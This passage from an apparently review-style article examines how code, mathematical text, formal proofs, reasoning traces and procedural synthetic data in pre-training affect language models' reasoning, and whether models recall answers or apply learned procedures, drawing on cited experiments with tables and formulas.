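Aryabumi and colleagues' experiments give this some support. They compared a model trained only on code from the web with models for which part of that code had been replaced. Replacing 20% of it with markup improved language reasoning by 2.8%. Replacing 15% with bug reports, notebooks and question-and-answer threads, which are close to what Zhao and colleagues call Code-NL, improved it by 6.3%. Mixed material therefore helped more than plain code, at least in models that had seen no ordinary text. But the largest gain, 9%, came from replacing 10% with formally verified synthetic Python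 problems. A broad definition of code can't easily explain that result, though the problems may also have included some explanation.

The theory also doesn't account for Ma and colleagues' results. They used plain Python files, without web pages or notebooks, and still saw small gains. Those files would normally have contained comments, which Zhao and colleagues removed. The comments might explain the gains, but the extra training data is at least as good an explanation.

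A more important difference may be what the models were trained on in place of code. Aryabumi and colleagues removed both GitHub and the question-and-answer site StackExchange from their text, which left their text-only model very little technical discussion. Zhao and colleagues' model without code was trained on plenty of Code-NL and extra mathematics. Both results could well be right if code is useful mainly to models trained on little other technical text.

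The studies also used different tests. Aryabumi and colleagues' reasoning score covers language tasks, whereas the largest losses in Zhao and colleagues' study are in advanced mathematics. The results conflict more directly on everyday language, where Aryabumi and colleagues found a gain of 3.4% and Zhao and colleagues found losses of around 2%. Size and architecture probably don't explain this, because Zhao and colleagues also tested a model with 1 billion parameters and no experts, which is between the two sizes that Aryabumi and colleagues used. It too did slightly worse on both common-sense tests when trained with code.

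Zhao and colleagues left Code-NL in every version of their corpus that they compared, so their claim that it produces the gains credited to code is an inference. The decisive experiment would be to remove Code-NL and keep the standalone code. A low value for standalone code also does not fit easily with the finding, covered in a later section, that code is over-represented among the documents that most influence models' reasoning. Benchmarks run straight after pre-training could also miss part of standalone code's value, since reinforcement learning can amplify habits that a model first learned from code.

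## What do mathematics, proofs and worked solutions add?

Mathematical writing is an obvious place for a model to learn reasoning, because much of it argues from assumptions to a conclusion. What a model can learn from a mathematical text depends on which steps of the argument the text includes, and this varies by type. Research papers present results to specialists and skip steps those readers can fill in. Worked solutions take a student through one problem in ordinary language and symbols. Formal proofs are programs in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. Reasoning traces, which usually come from another language model, record an attempt at a problem, often with false starts and checks.

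### One theorem in prose and in Lean

If a number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, then twice that number leaves a remainder of 1. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, use this small theorem as an example. In prose, the proof can be very short:

> Call the number n. Then n ≡ 3 (mod 5), so 2n = n + n ≡ 3 + 3 ≡ 1 (mod 5).

The notation a ≡ b (mod 5) means that a and b leave the same remainder when divided by 5. A language model that the team trained wrote this Lean proof of the same theorem (the names are shortened):

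```lean
theorem twice (n : ℕ) (h : n % 5 = 3) : 2 * n % 5 = 1 := by
  rw [mul_mod, h]
  simp only [h, mul_one]
```

The first line states the theorem, where `%` means remainder and `h` names the assumption. The next line rewrites the goal with `mul_mod`, a library theorem that allows taking remainders before multiplying, and then with `h`. The goal becomes `2 % 5 * 3 % 5 = 1`. The last line is a command to simplify this, and Lean does the arithmetic automatically.

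To predict the final 1 in the prose version, a model needs two steps that the text omits, that 3 + 3 is 6 and that 6 leaves a remainder of 1. In the Lean version, the model has to predict which library theorem applies, but never the result of a calculation. The Lean file also omits the intermediate goal, which Lean shows to the person writing the proof but doesn't save. Similarly, the text of the Python program in the previous section didn't include the running total. Azerbayev and colleagues therefore included goals extracted from Lean and Isabelle, another proof language, in their training data, so that a model could learn to predict a step from the goal it acts on. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) goes further by having GPT-4o describe each goal in words and explain how one leads to the next.

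A research paper would probably use the theorem without comment. In a reasoning trace, a model might try n = 8, compute that 2n = 16 leaves a remainder of 1, write that one example is not a proof, and then substitute n = 5k + 3 to get 2n = 5(2k + 1) + 1. The trace is longer than either proof, but it shows how someone might find a proof.

### Research papers and web pages

Google's Minerva, from 2022, was an early demonstration of what mathematical text can add. Its developers further trained an existing language model, PaLM, on a collection of 38.5 billion tokens from arXiv and the web. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored 33.6% on MATH. Google released neither the model nor the data, so Azerbayev and colleagues built an open counterpart, Llemma. They started from Code Llama, a model already trained on a lot of code, and continued training on Proof-Pile-2, which contains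 29 billion tokens of arXiv papers, 15 billion of mathematical web pages and 11 billion of mathematical code. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 4.5% to 18.0% on MATH and from 10.5% to 36.4% on GSM8K.

Such scores are very low by current standards. According to *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B gets 96.4% on a selection of MATH problems after post-training. The early experiments are still useful because they compared corpora publicly.

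Llemma's gains don't show which part of Proof-Pile-2 produced them. Azerbayev and colleagues tried six ratios of papers to web pages to code in short training runs and measured how well each model predicted the solutions in MATH's training set. The best ratio was 2:4:1, but the six results differed by less than 1%.

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) found much larger differences between corpora. They trained separate copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on different mathematical corpora, for 150 billion tokens each.

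| Corpus | Size (tokens) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| MathPile (over 85% arXiv) | 8.9 billion | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| arXiv papers only | 28.0 billion | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| OpenWebMath (web pages) | 13.6 billion | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| Proof-Pile-2 (papers, web pages, code) | 51.9 billion | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus (web pages) | 120.2 billion | 23.8 | 13.6 |

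Training on arXiv papers made almost no difference. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse afterwards, and its success rate at turning prose proofs into formal ones in Isabelle fell from 21.7% to 16.4% with MathPile and 11.9% with the other arXiv collection. Repetition doesn't explain the gap between papers and web pages, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model learned much more from OpenWebMath despite going through it about 11 times, compared with about five times for the larger arXiv collection.

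The tests probably explain part of this result. They consist mostly of school and competition problems, and a web page is much more likely than a research paper to contain a similar problem with a worked solution. Shao and colleagues also warn that they didn't test papers combined with other text or in larger models. *MathPile* (2023) reports average gains of up to 5% from further training on its mostly arXiv corpus, so the result may depend on the starting model or the training set-up.

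The final DeepSeekMath recipe still included 10% arXiv papers, alongside 56% mathematical web pages. The team found those pages by training a classifier on OpenWebMath and running it over Common Crawl. They then looked for mathematical sites the classifier had only partly covered, added pages from those sites to its training examples, and repeated the process. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 36.2% on MATH, slightly above the largest Minerva model, which had 77 times as many parameters.

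That model also started from one trained on code, and a smaller test suggests why. A 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 21.9% on GSM8K when it trained on 400 billion tokens of code before the mathematics, 19.1% when it trained on general text first, and 20.5% with mathematics alone. It scored only 17.6% when it trained on code and mathematics mixed together. The order mattered, as it did in Aryabumi and colleagues' experiments, though training on code first added only 1.4 points over mathematics alone.

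### Do formal proofs help with informal problems?

If training on formal proofs taught a model to argue carefully because the proofs are guaranteed to be valid, it should improve the model's answers to problems in ordinary language. A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests this directly by adding formal proofs to pre-training data or removing them, and measuring informal reasoning.

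Part of the difficulty is that little formal text exists. Azerbayev and colleagues report that one large code collection had over 700 gigabytes of Python but only 322 megabytes of Lean. Proof-Pile-2 has over 1.5 billion tokens of formal mathematics, under 3% of the corpus, and the team didn't train a version of Llemma without this formal text. Llemma proved more theorems than Code Llama, but this doesn't show that the formal text also helped it with GSM8K.

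Developers now make formal data from informal data. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) describes a system that starts from a large set of formal statements, tries to prove them, and adds its successful proofs to the training data for the next round. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) reports a collection of about 1.52 million formal statements, only 0.22 million of which come with verified proofs and detailed explanations in words. If a model improved after training on such a collection, the improvement might come from the problems and explanations instead of the Lean code.

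*FormalMATH* (2025) tests the opposite direction, whether informal reasoning helps with formal proof, on two provers that can write out their reasoning before a Lean proof. Both did best with this plain chain of thought. Also giving them a solution in natural language did not improve their results, possibly because steps in prose don't correspond to the commands Lean accepts. In the two proofs about remainders, for example, the prose adds n to itself, while the Lean proof multiplies remainders. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, similarly cautions that better scores on informal problems don't by themselves demonstrate an ability to write formal proofs. If skill transfers poorly from informal to formal work, it may also transfer poorly the other way, but that is only a guess.

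A direct test would train one model on mathematical web pages and another with some of those pages replaced by an equal amount of formal proof text, then compare the two on problems written in prose. The test should include versions of the proof text with and without the intermediate goals, because raw proof files omit them. It should also use real proofs, since the derivations that programs generate in bulk, covered in the next section, have no mathematical subject matter.

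*Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving* (2026) identifies recognising which technique a problem needs as the main difficulty in informal proving, which suggests that validity may not be what models lack most. A finished proof, formal or not, applies its technique without showing how the author found it. The paper's training data therefore gives the core technique and a sketch before each proof, and models trained on it did significantly better on difficult problems.

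### Reasoning traces in pre-training or later

Reasoning traces can include that search, which is one reason developers want them. They also pass on a teacher model's way of breaking up problems, expressing uncertainty and deciding when to stop, according to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026). The word "wait", for instance, often introduces a correction in traces. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports that the SmolLM3 base model, whose training data included traces, writes it about four times per 1,000 tokens. A model can pick up the word without learning to find its mistakes, so traces that sound thoughtful aren't good evidence of better reasoning.

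Developers used to save reasoning traces for post-training. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is better to include them from the start. They pre-trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One had no dedicated reasoning data. For the other three, questions with reasoned answers made up 20% of the training text. These came from a large, diverse collection of 336 billion tokens with short answers of mixed quality, from a small collection of 1.2 million long solutions by strong models, or from both. The team then fine-tuned the models. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on the small, high-quality collection.

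| Reasoning data in pre-training | Average after pre-training | Mathematics after pre-training | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 47.2 | 29.9 |
| Small, high-quality | 55.0 | 52.6 | 37.3 |
| Large, diverse | 64.1 | 75.6 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 72.4 | 51.0 |

The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so lower scores on them don't mean a model got worse. In pre-training, the diverse collection helped far more than the high-quality one. Nearly all the gain was in mathematics, science and code. On four tests of common sense and reading, the average rose only from 75.6 to 76.5.

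In fine-tuning, quality mattered more than diversity. The three models with reasoning data in their pre-training averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small, high-quality collection and 31.5 after fine-tuning on the diverse one. But they were worse at following instructions after fine-tuning on the high-quality collection, scoring 43.6 compared with 54.6. After reinforcement learning, the model that had both collections in pre-training scored nearly 19 points higher than the baseline.

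Akter and colleagues credit diversity in pre-training with a headline gain of 11 points, but that is the gain over having no reasoning data. The gain over the small, high-quality collection is 9 points. They also credit quality in fine-tuning with a headline gain of 15 points, which seems to be the difference between models with and without reasoning data in pre-training after the same fine-tuning. Changing only the fine-tuning data makes a difference of 13.5 points.

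The two pre-training collections also differed in ways other than diversity. The high-quality solutions average over 10,000 tokens, so the whole collection has at least 12 billion. To fill 200 billion tokens of training, the model may have seen each of these solutions up to 17 times, whereas the diverse collection was large enough not to repeat. The model could also process only 8,192 tokens at once during pre-training, so it would seldom have seen a whole high-quality solution. Some of the apparent advantage of diversity may therefore come from using text that was not repeated and was short enough to process whole.

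"Quality" in fine-tuning data seems to mean mostly length. Keeping only the answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the diverse collection, raised a model's average score after fine-tuning from 32.8 to 42.7. But *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on only the beginning and end of each trace works better than using the whole trace, which suggests that much of the middle is redundant.

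Akter and colleagues also conclude that a model without early reasoning data can't catch up through fine-tuning. When they doubled the baseline's fine-tuning data, its average rose to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model with early reasoning data. But this closed more than half the gap, and the comparison didn't equalise the total amount of reasoning data. The weakest model was trained on about 200 billion tokens of it before fine-tuning, far more than the baseline got from the extra fine-tuning data. The experiment is good evidence that a lot of reasoning data in pre-training has lasting effects, but it doesn't show whether the same tokens would do less if they came later.

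### Single facts and chains of facts

The models with early traces also saw less ordinary text, because all the models had the same total training budget. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off in an artificial world where the researchers controlled which facts appeared in which kind of text.

One of their worlds has 32 people and 32 relations, such as "assessor" and "trainer". Each relation links every person to one other person, which gives 1,024 facts. Some training texts contain a single fact, such as that Nevaeh's assessor is Jesse. Others are traces that link several facts. For the question "Who is the trainer of Nevaeh's assessor?", the first step of the trace is that Nevaeh's assessor is Jesse, the second is that Jesse's trainer is Delaney, and the answer is Delaney.

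Every fact appears by itself, but the researchers kept some facts out of all the traces. They then asked questions that need at least one of those facts. To answer, a model has to use a fact it has only seen alone as a step in a chain, so the questions test whether it can combine known steps in new ways.

Training on a mixture of single facts and traces worked better than training on either alone. A model trained only on single facts gets no practice in linking them, and one trained only on traces never sees the facts they leave out. Longer chains needed a larger share of single facts. In the experiment with people, chains of four facts worked best with more single-fact text than chains of two or three did.

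Huang and colleagues derived the same trend mathematically for a much simpler network. Let β be the weight that training gives to single facts, so that traces get 1 − β. Let L be the number of steps in a trace and p the share of facts that appear in traces. When the world is large, the reduction in error on the missing facts after a fixed amount of training is roughly proportional to

$$g(\beta) = \beta\,(1-\beta)\left[\beta + \frac{1-\beta}{pL}\right]$$

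Each factor has a meaning. The first β is there because the network can learn the missing facts only from single-fact text. The factor 1 − β is there because only traces train the later steps of a chain. The bracket measures how strongly training teaches the other facts, which appear in both kinds of text and which the network needs before it can learn from traces how to link them. The traces' contribution to the bracket shrinks as L grows, because each step then gets a smaller part of a trace's weight, and more single-fact text has to make up for it. The best value of β is

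$$\beta^{*} = \frac{1}{2 - pL + \sqrt{(pL)^2 - pL + 1}}$$

If half the facts appear in traces, this is 0.50 for two steps, 0.58 for four and 0.62 for eight, and it never exceeds two thirds. The formula also implies that a model needs less single-fact text when traces cover fewer facts, because the traces then repeat those facts more often and the model learns them more thoroughly. In the experiments with ordinary transformers, the trend was less regular, and several mixtures often did about equally well.

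The researchers then pre-trained a 150-million-parameter model of the Olmo 3 design on 10 billion tokens of real mathematical text, a mix of web pages from the FineMath collection and worked solutions from the MathLake dataset. They measured the model's loss on the solutions to GSM8K problems, using natural logarithms.

| Share of worked solutions | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
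| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 30% | 1.674 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

When worked solutions made up 20% of the training text, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 20%, compared with 17% when it trained only on web pages. The difference between the 10% and 20% shares is too small to mean much. The very poor result at 100% comes largely from repetition. There were only 277 million tokens of worked solutions, so the model went through them about 36 times, and its loss on them fell to 0.2 while its loss on GSM8K kept rising. Even at a 20% share, it saw each solution about seven times. With a larger collection, the best share could well be higher.

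To test the effect of timing, the team kept worked solutions at 20% of the total but began some runs with web pages only. The final loss was 1.744 when the solutions were mixed in from the start, 1.771 when they were added 40% of the way through, and 2.411 when they were added at 80%. (The same mixture has a loss of 1.608 in the table, so the two sets of runs aren't directly comparable.) Loss was lower the earlier the solutions were added, but the last run used only worked solutions for its final fifth, so the concentration of the data changed along with its timing.

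In the *Olmix* experiments, models of 15 million parameters or more could rank mixtures fairly well for models of a billion, so the 150-million-parameter model used by Huang and colleagues isn't too small to be informative. But they measured only loss, and a model can lower its loss on worked solutions by learning their usual phrasing, without solving more problems. The mathematical web pages in FineMath also contain plenty of derivations, so it isn't a collection of single facts. The results support the claims that some worked solutions can help from the start and that too many repetitions hurt. They can't establish that 20% is the right share for a large model, or that the formula from the artificial world explains what happens with real mathematics.

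Huang and colleagues also didn't fine-tune their models, and the mixture that is best after pre-training may not be best after later training. In Akter and colleagues' experiment, adding the high-quality solutions to the diverse collection didn't change the average score after pre-training, but the model pre-trained on both was four points ahead after fine-tuning.

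## Can text with structure but no meaning teach a model anything useful?

Worked solutions contain both facts and methods, so when they improve a model it is hard to tell which helped. Some researchers avoid this problem by training on text that contains no facts. They write a short program that generates procedural data, such as strings of brackets, lists of numbers or abstract derivations, and train a new model on it briefly before ordinary pre-training. This first stage is called pre-pretraining. If the model then learns English faster, the cause must be either the structure of the data or a side effect of the extra training, such as parameters of a size that makes later training easier. Experimenters can test for side effects separately.

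### Brackets, duplicates and derivations

Three examples give an idea of what this text looks like:

```
Nested brackets     ( [ { } ] )

Duplicate removal   7 2 7 5 2 | 7 2 5

Derivation          premises:  H → (G ∨ F);  H;  G → Q;  F → P
                    goal:      Q ∨ P
                    steps:     G ∨ F;  Q ∨ P
```

In the bracket string, a closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. After `( [ { }`, the next symbol may open a new pair, but if it closes one it must be `]`. A model can't predict which will happen, but it can rule out `)` and `}` if it keeps track of what is open. In a long string, the matching bracket may be far back. In a looser version, pairs can cross, as in `( [ { ] ) }`, so the model only needs a count of the open brackets of each kind.

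In the duplicate-removal task, the numbers before the bar are random, so nothing can predict them. After the bar, the model has to copy the list without the repeats. After writing 7 and 2, it has to find its place in the original list, skip the second 7 and write 5.

In the derivation, → means "if … then" and ∨ means "or". H and "if H then G or F" give "G or F". Since G implies Q and F implies P, "Q or P" follows. To predict the first step, a model has to find two premises that fit together and copy the right letters from them. The last step is easier to predict because it repeats the goal. The program that generates derivations renames the letters from one copy to the next, so a rule tied to the letter G would soon fail. The model has to solve the same binding problem as in the syllogism about wugs.

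### Warming up on brackets and lists

Researchers had already trained older kinds of networks on music and artificial grammars before training them on language. Much of the recent work builds on Hu and colleagues (2025), who trained models of up to a billion parameters on crossing brackets for 500 steps and then on web text. Yamaguchi and colleagues recount that this first stage let the models learn more from the same amount of web text and made them better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that brackets give a model a head start on grammar. Clauses nest much as brackets do, as in "the dog that the cat chased barked", where "barked" belongs with "dog".

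Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, compared ten kinds of procedural data to find out which skills each teaches. They started with tiny transformers, most with two layers. In one test, the input lists 30 markers, each followed by a value, then repeats one marker, and the model must output its value. Models trained on this task from a random start reached 11% accuracy, while models first trained on nested brackets reached 98%. When the researchers shuffled the symbols within each bracket string, which destroys the nesting, accuracy dropped to 10%.

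The benefit was narrow, however. The same bracket training lowered accuracy on sorting from 83% to 56%, and on addition with the digits reversed from 76% to 36%. Training on a cellular automaton, a row of 0s and 1s that changes by a fixed rule, raised the addition score to 91% but didn't improve retrieval. The researchers also shuffled the trained parameters within each layer, which preserves their sizes but not their arrangement. Shuffling removed the benefit on every task except sorting, where some remained, so the parameters' sizes alone can't explain most of the benefit.

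Jiang and colleagues then trained models of about 124 million parameters on web text, code or mathematics. Starting with just 2.1 million tokens of procedural data, between 0.1% and 0.3% of the total, noticeably lowered the loss. The most useful data came from removing duplicates, sorting, and merging two lists. Models that started this way needed only 55% of the web text to match models that didn't. The figures were 67% for code and 86% for mathematics, though the mathematics result required 10.4 million procedural tokens.

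The advantage also held for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, whose perplexity on web text fell from 28.8 to 27.3. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and a value of 28 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. The gains on question-answering tests were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 37.3% to 38.2% on a school science test and from 27.6% to 28.3% on the common-sense test HellaSwag, where guessing would give 25%. These experiments are good evidence that procedural data speeds up later learning, but they show little about reasoning.

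### Warming up on logic

Derivations are much closer to reasoning than lists or brackets. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) collected 247 patterns of inference: 49 from propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or" and "if"; 77 from syllogistic logic; and 121 from first-order logic, which adds relations and words like "every" and "some". One of them is the pattern of the syllogism about poodles, traditionally called Barbara. A program picked a goal and worked backwards through these patterns to find premises for it.

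The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They compared it with models first trained on brackets or lists instead of derivations, and with one trained only on FineWeb-Edu.

| First stage | Perplexity on web text | Average on 17 elementary tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3 |
| Lists | 11.088 | 76.8 |
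| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3 |
| Derivations | 11.074 | 87.4 |

The models trained first on brackets and first on derivations reached the same perplexity, but their scores differ by seven points. Even the perplexities in the first and last rows differ by only about 0.014 bits per token. As with the repeated names in the syllogisms, a useful skill may hardly change an average over all tokens. The model trained first on derivations also reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model without a first stage, a reduction far larger than the 2.5 billion tokens of logic added in its first stage.

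The first stage also had a lasting effect on the network. After the researchers deleted about a third of the weights of the model trained on derivations, it still did as well as an intact model that had skipped the first stage.

The 17 tasks are elementary, however. They cover string manipulation, changing word forms, reading comprehension and combinations of simple skills, so a high score doesn't show that a model can follow a long argument. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one model with a first stage reached 80%. This rule would exclude any task that only the ordinary model had mastered, which biases the comparison somewhat in favour of the first stage. It matters less when comparing derivations with brackets, since a model trained on either could qualify a task.

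### Larger models and realistic corpora

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the benefit holds for models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on the web, code and mathematics mixtures described at the start. Their first stage lasted 500 steps, or about a billion tokens, and most models then trained on 21 billion tokens of ordinary data. They averaged each model's scores on ten tests of reading comprehension, science, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage.

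Crossing brackets raised this average by 0.8 points for models with 500 million parameters, 1.4 for those with a billion and 1.3 for those with 3 billion. Control models trained for the same 500 steps on ordinary text barely improved, so the extra training alone didn't produce the gain. In two runs with 3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain was still 1.6 and 1.2 points at the end. With 7 billion parameters, it averaged 0.6 points and had reached 1.0 by the last measurement, at 75.5 billion tokens. In one of the long runs, the ordinary model needed at least 21 billion more tokens to catch up.

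Most of these configurations ran only once. The researchers repeated one, with 3 billion parameters, from three random starts and got gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so at least that result is reliable.

The results don't fit the idea that brackets give a model a head start on grammar. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, training on crossing brackets gave a stable gain in only one of 12 combinations of model size and corpus. Jiang and colleagues did find that their largest model's BLiMP score rose from 73.2% to 75.5%, but Yamaguchi and colleagues show that scores on this test vary a lot from one checkpoint to the next. The brackets more reliably reduced the loss on passages that repeat an earlier list of nouns, which fell in all 12 combinations and stably in seven.

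Other first stages, tested with 3 billion parameters, point the same way:

| First stage | Average test score | BLiMP | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers showing which pairs match | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automaton | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Duplicate removal | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The cellular automaton has no nested grammar, but training on it helped about as much as training on brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore conclude that a useful first stage of training teaches a model to find information at a specific earlier position in the text, whereas removing duplicates only requires a record of which numbers have appeared.

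That explanation of the failure is doubtful, although a model that removes duplicates does have to keep its place in the original list, while crossing brackets need only a count. Scores after training on duplicate removal had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 points between checkpoints, compared with at most 1.2 for the other tasks, which suggests that training had become unstable. The task also differed between studies. Jiang and colleagues, who found duplicate removal helpful, used lists of at most 64 numbers in their main experiments and trained only on the answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues used documents of 2,048 numbers and seem to have included the random, unpredictable part in the loss.

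The gain from brackets also depended on the corpus. Raising the share of mathematics from 1.3% to 17% didn't change it, so ordinary mathematics doesn't make the brackets redundant. But when the researchers removed all web text and left only code and mathematics, the gain fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. This may be because all ten tests use ordinary English, and a model that has read almost none may do too badly on them for its first stage of training to matter. Jiang and colleagues found clear improvements in predicting code, so the smaller gain doesn't show that brackets are useless for learning it.

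### Reasoning structure or better lookup?

Procedural data may teach a model something about the structure of reasoning, such as how to bind variables and use one conclusion to reach the next, or it may just make the model better at copying and looking things up. The largest gains in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments support the second explanation, because they came on tests whose answers depend on earlier parts of a passage. Better lookup would still be useful for reasoning, since a model has to find a premise before applying it, but it wouldn't help the model choose which premise to apply.

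Lookup probably isn't the whole explanation, though. In the experiment with three random starts, one model got slightly worse on the repeated lists but gained as much as the others on the ten tests. Across the 12 combinations, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.2 between improvement on repeated lists and improvement in test scores. The measure of lookup is crude, because it averages the loss over the whole passage, most of which isn't a repeat.

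Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest that lookup doesn't explain all of the benefit. Training on merged lists was among the best preparations for English and code, yet their tiny models scored 10% on the retrieval task after it. They also tried keeping only part of the network after the first stage. A transformer's attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its other main layers, called MLPs, process each position separately. Keeping the trained attention layers worked best for code, as we would expect if the benefit came from lookup. But keeping the MLPs worked best for English, which lookup doesn't easily explain.

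*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific skill. Its procedural data describes items going into and out of a stack, like a pile of plates, where the last item in is the first out. If A and B go in, one item comes out, and then C goes in, the stack holds A and C. In a queue, the first item in is the first out, so the same operations leave B and C. A model can work out what is left in a queue by counting the removals and skipping that many items from the start. For a stack, it has to match each removal with the item that was removed, as with nested brackets.

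The researchers trained models of 135 and 360 million parameters on stacks, then on web text, and fine-tuned them on questions that combine several facts from a supplied text. Stack training improved the smaller model by up to 3.9 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer, but barely changed its loss on web text. The gains came on questions where one answer leads to the next, such as finding France's capital and then that city's climate, with no consistent gain on questions that compare two separate facts. Models trained on queues reached a similar loss on web text but did worse on these questions than models with no procedural training.

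An artificial test gave the same result. The model reads a shuffled list of links that form a ring of ten nodes and must name the node up to four steps ahead. Models that had trained on stacks became nearly perfect at every distance, while models trained only on language still failed at four steps.

Each step in the ring is a lookup, and the model needs the result of one lookup to make the next, as in a derivation where one conclusion serves as a premise for another. So the stack results are the best evidence in these studies that meaningless text can teach a part of reasoning beyond copying. But the ring doesn't require a model to choose between rules or notice that a premise is missing. These models are also far smaller than the ones Yamaguchi and colleagues trained, and the ten tests in that study weren't designed to measure such chains.

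Shinnick and colleagues also found that stack data helped much less when mixed into the web text than when it came first, and did not help at all after pre-training. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) did report a benefit from mixing, but with much more varied data, including logic, planning, grammar and equations, some of it with worked steps. The best mix had one token of this material for every two of ordinary text. It lowered the loss on the answers to a set of reasoning tests and, slightly, on ordinary text. But the tests include logic and mathematics, which resemble the added data much more than English resembles a string of brackets. The models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Lacombe and colleagues did not test whether the improvement carries over to less formal reasoning, such as legal argument.

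## Do models recall answers from the corpus or apply learned procedures?

The experiments so far changed what a model trained on and measured what it could then do. Researchers can also work backwards from a model's answers to the documents in its corpus. If a model recalls answers, its success should depend on text that contains those answers, whereas if it applies a procedure, its success should depend on text that shows the procedure, even with different numbers.

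### Counting numbers

The simplest way to connect answers to a corpus is to count. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, however often each number appears in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters that trained on the Pile. They took common numbers below 100, paired them with the numbers from 1 to 50, and asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" after a few solved examples. They then counted how often each first number appears in the Pile and calculated a performance gap:

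$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{most frequent } 10\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{least frequent } 10\%)$$

With two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. This gap grew to 89.9 points when the researchers instead counted how often the first number appears within five words of the correct answer. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between problems with 24 and problems with 23. Addition was easier, with 88.2% accuracy and a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data. The model clearly had no method of multiplying that worked equally well on every number.

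The gap disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. GPT-J got every question right after 16 examples, and a model that makes no mistakes can't have a gap. Razeghi and colleagues think a gap of zero may be necessary for reasoning but isn't sufficient. A model could also reach it by storing all the answers.

They also make no claim about causes. Numbers such as 2 and 10 are probably among the most frequent, and they are easy to multiply by, so the gap may partly reflect how easy the problems are. Frequency could also matter even if models don't recall answers. A model that has seen 24 more often may represent it better and so apply the same method to it more reliably. The next section covers a related effect, in which models do worse when the correct answer is improbable text.

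### Counting related phrases

Few tasks are as easy to count as arithmetic. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, extended the idea to pairs of phrases, one from a question and one from its answer. A separate program picks out pairs with related meanings, such as "tallest mountain" and "Mount Everest". For a question phrase $s^x$ and an answer phrase $s^y$, they calculate

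$$P_{\text{corpus}}(s^y \mid s^x) = \frac{C(s^x, s^y)}{C(s^x)}$$

where $C(s^x, s^y)$ counts how often both phrases appear in the same document and $C(s^x)$ counts the question phrase. If "tallest mountain" appears 1,000 times, and both phrases appear together 400 times, the result is 0.4. The researchers then look up the probability that the model gives to the same answer phrase when it reads the question. They define distributional memorization as the Spearman correlation between the two sets of probabilities over all the pairs in a test. This correlation compares rankings, so it is high if the phrases that the corpus makes most likely are also the ones the model finds most likely.

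They applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters that trained on the Pile.

| Task | Distributional memorization | Change as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | Above 0.35 | Rises |
| MMLU, subjects that mostly need knowledge | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| MMLU, subjects that need calculation or logic | Lower for three-word phrases, similar for five-word phrases | Falls |
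| Translation | Not significant | Larger models write more phrase pairs that the corpus lacks |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Not significant | The two rankings disagree more |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorization for factual questions and on generalization for reasoning. Their evidence on factual questions is convincing, because larger models were more accurate and their probabilities followed corpus frequencies more closely. The evidence on mathematics is much weaker. They infer generalization only from a low correlation between the models' probabilities and corpus frequencies, but a model that can't do the task would also show a low correlation, and the Pythia models got less than 5% of the GSM8K questions right. The researchers counted new phrase pairs only for translation, although they also claim in their summary that models produce novel output on reasoning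 tasks.

In the larger models, performance on all four tasks improved with the number of related phrase pairs in the corpus. Wang and colleagues point out that this correlation is consistent with both recall and learned procedures. More pages about fractions give a model more answers to store and more examples from which to learn how fractions work.

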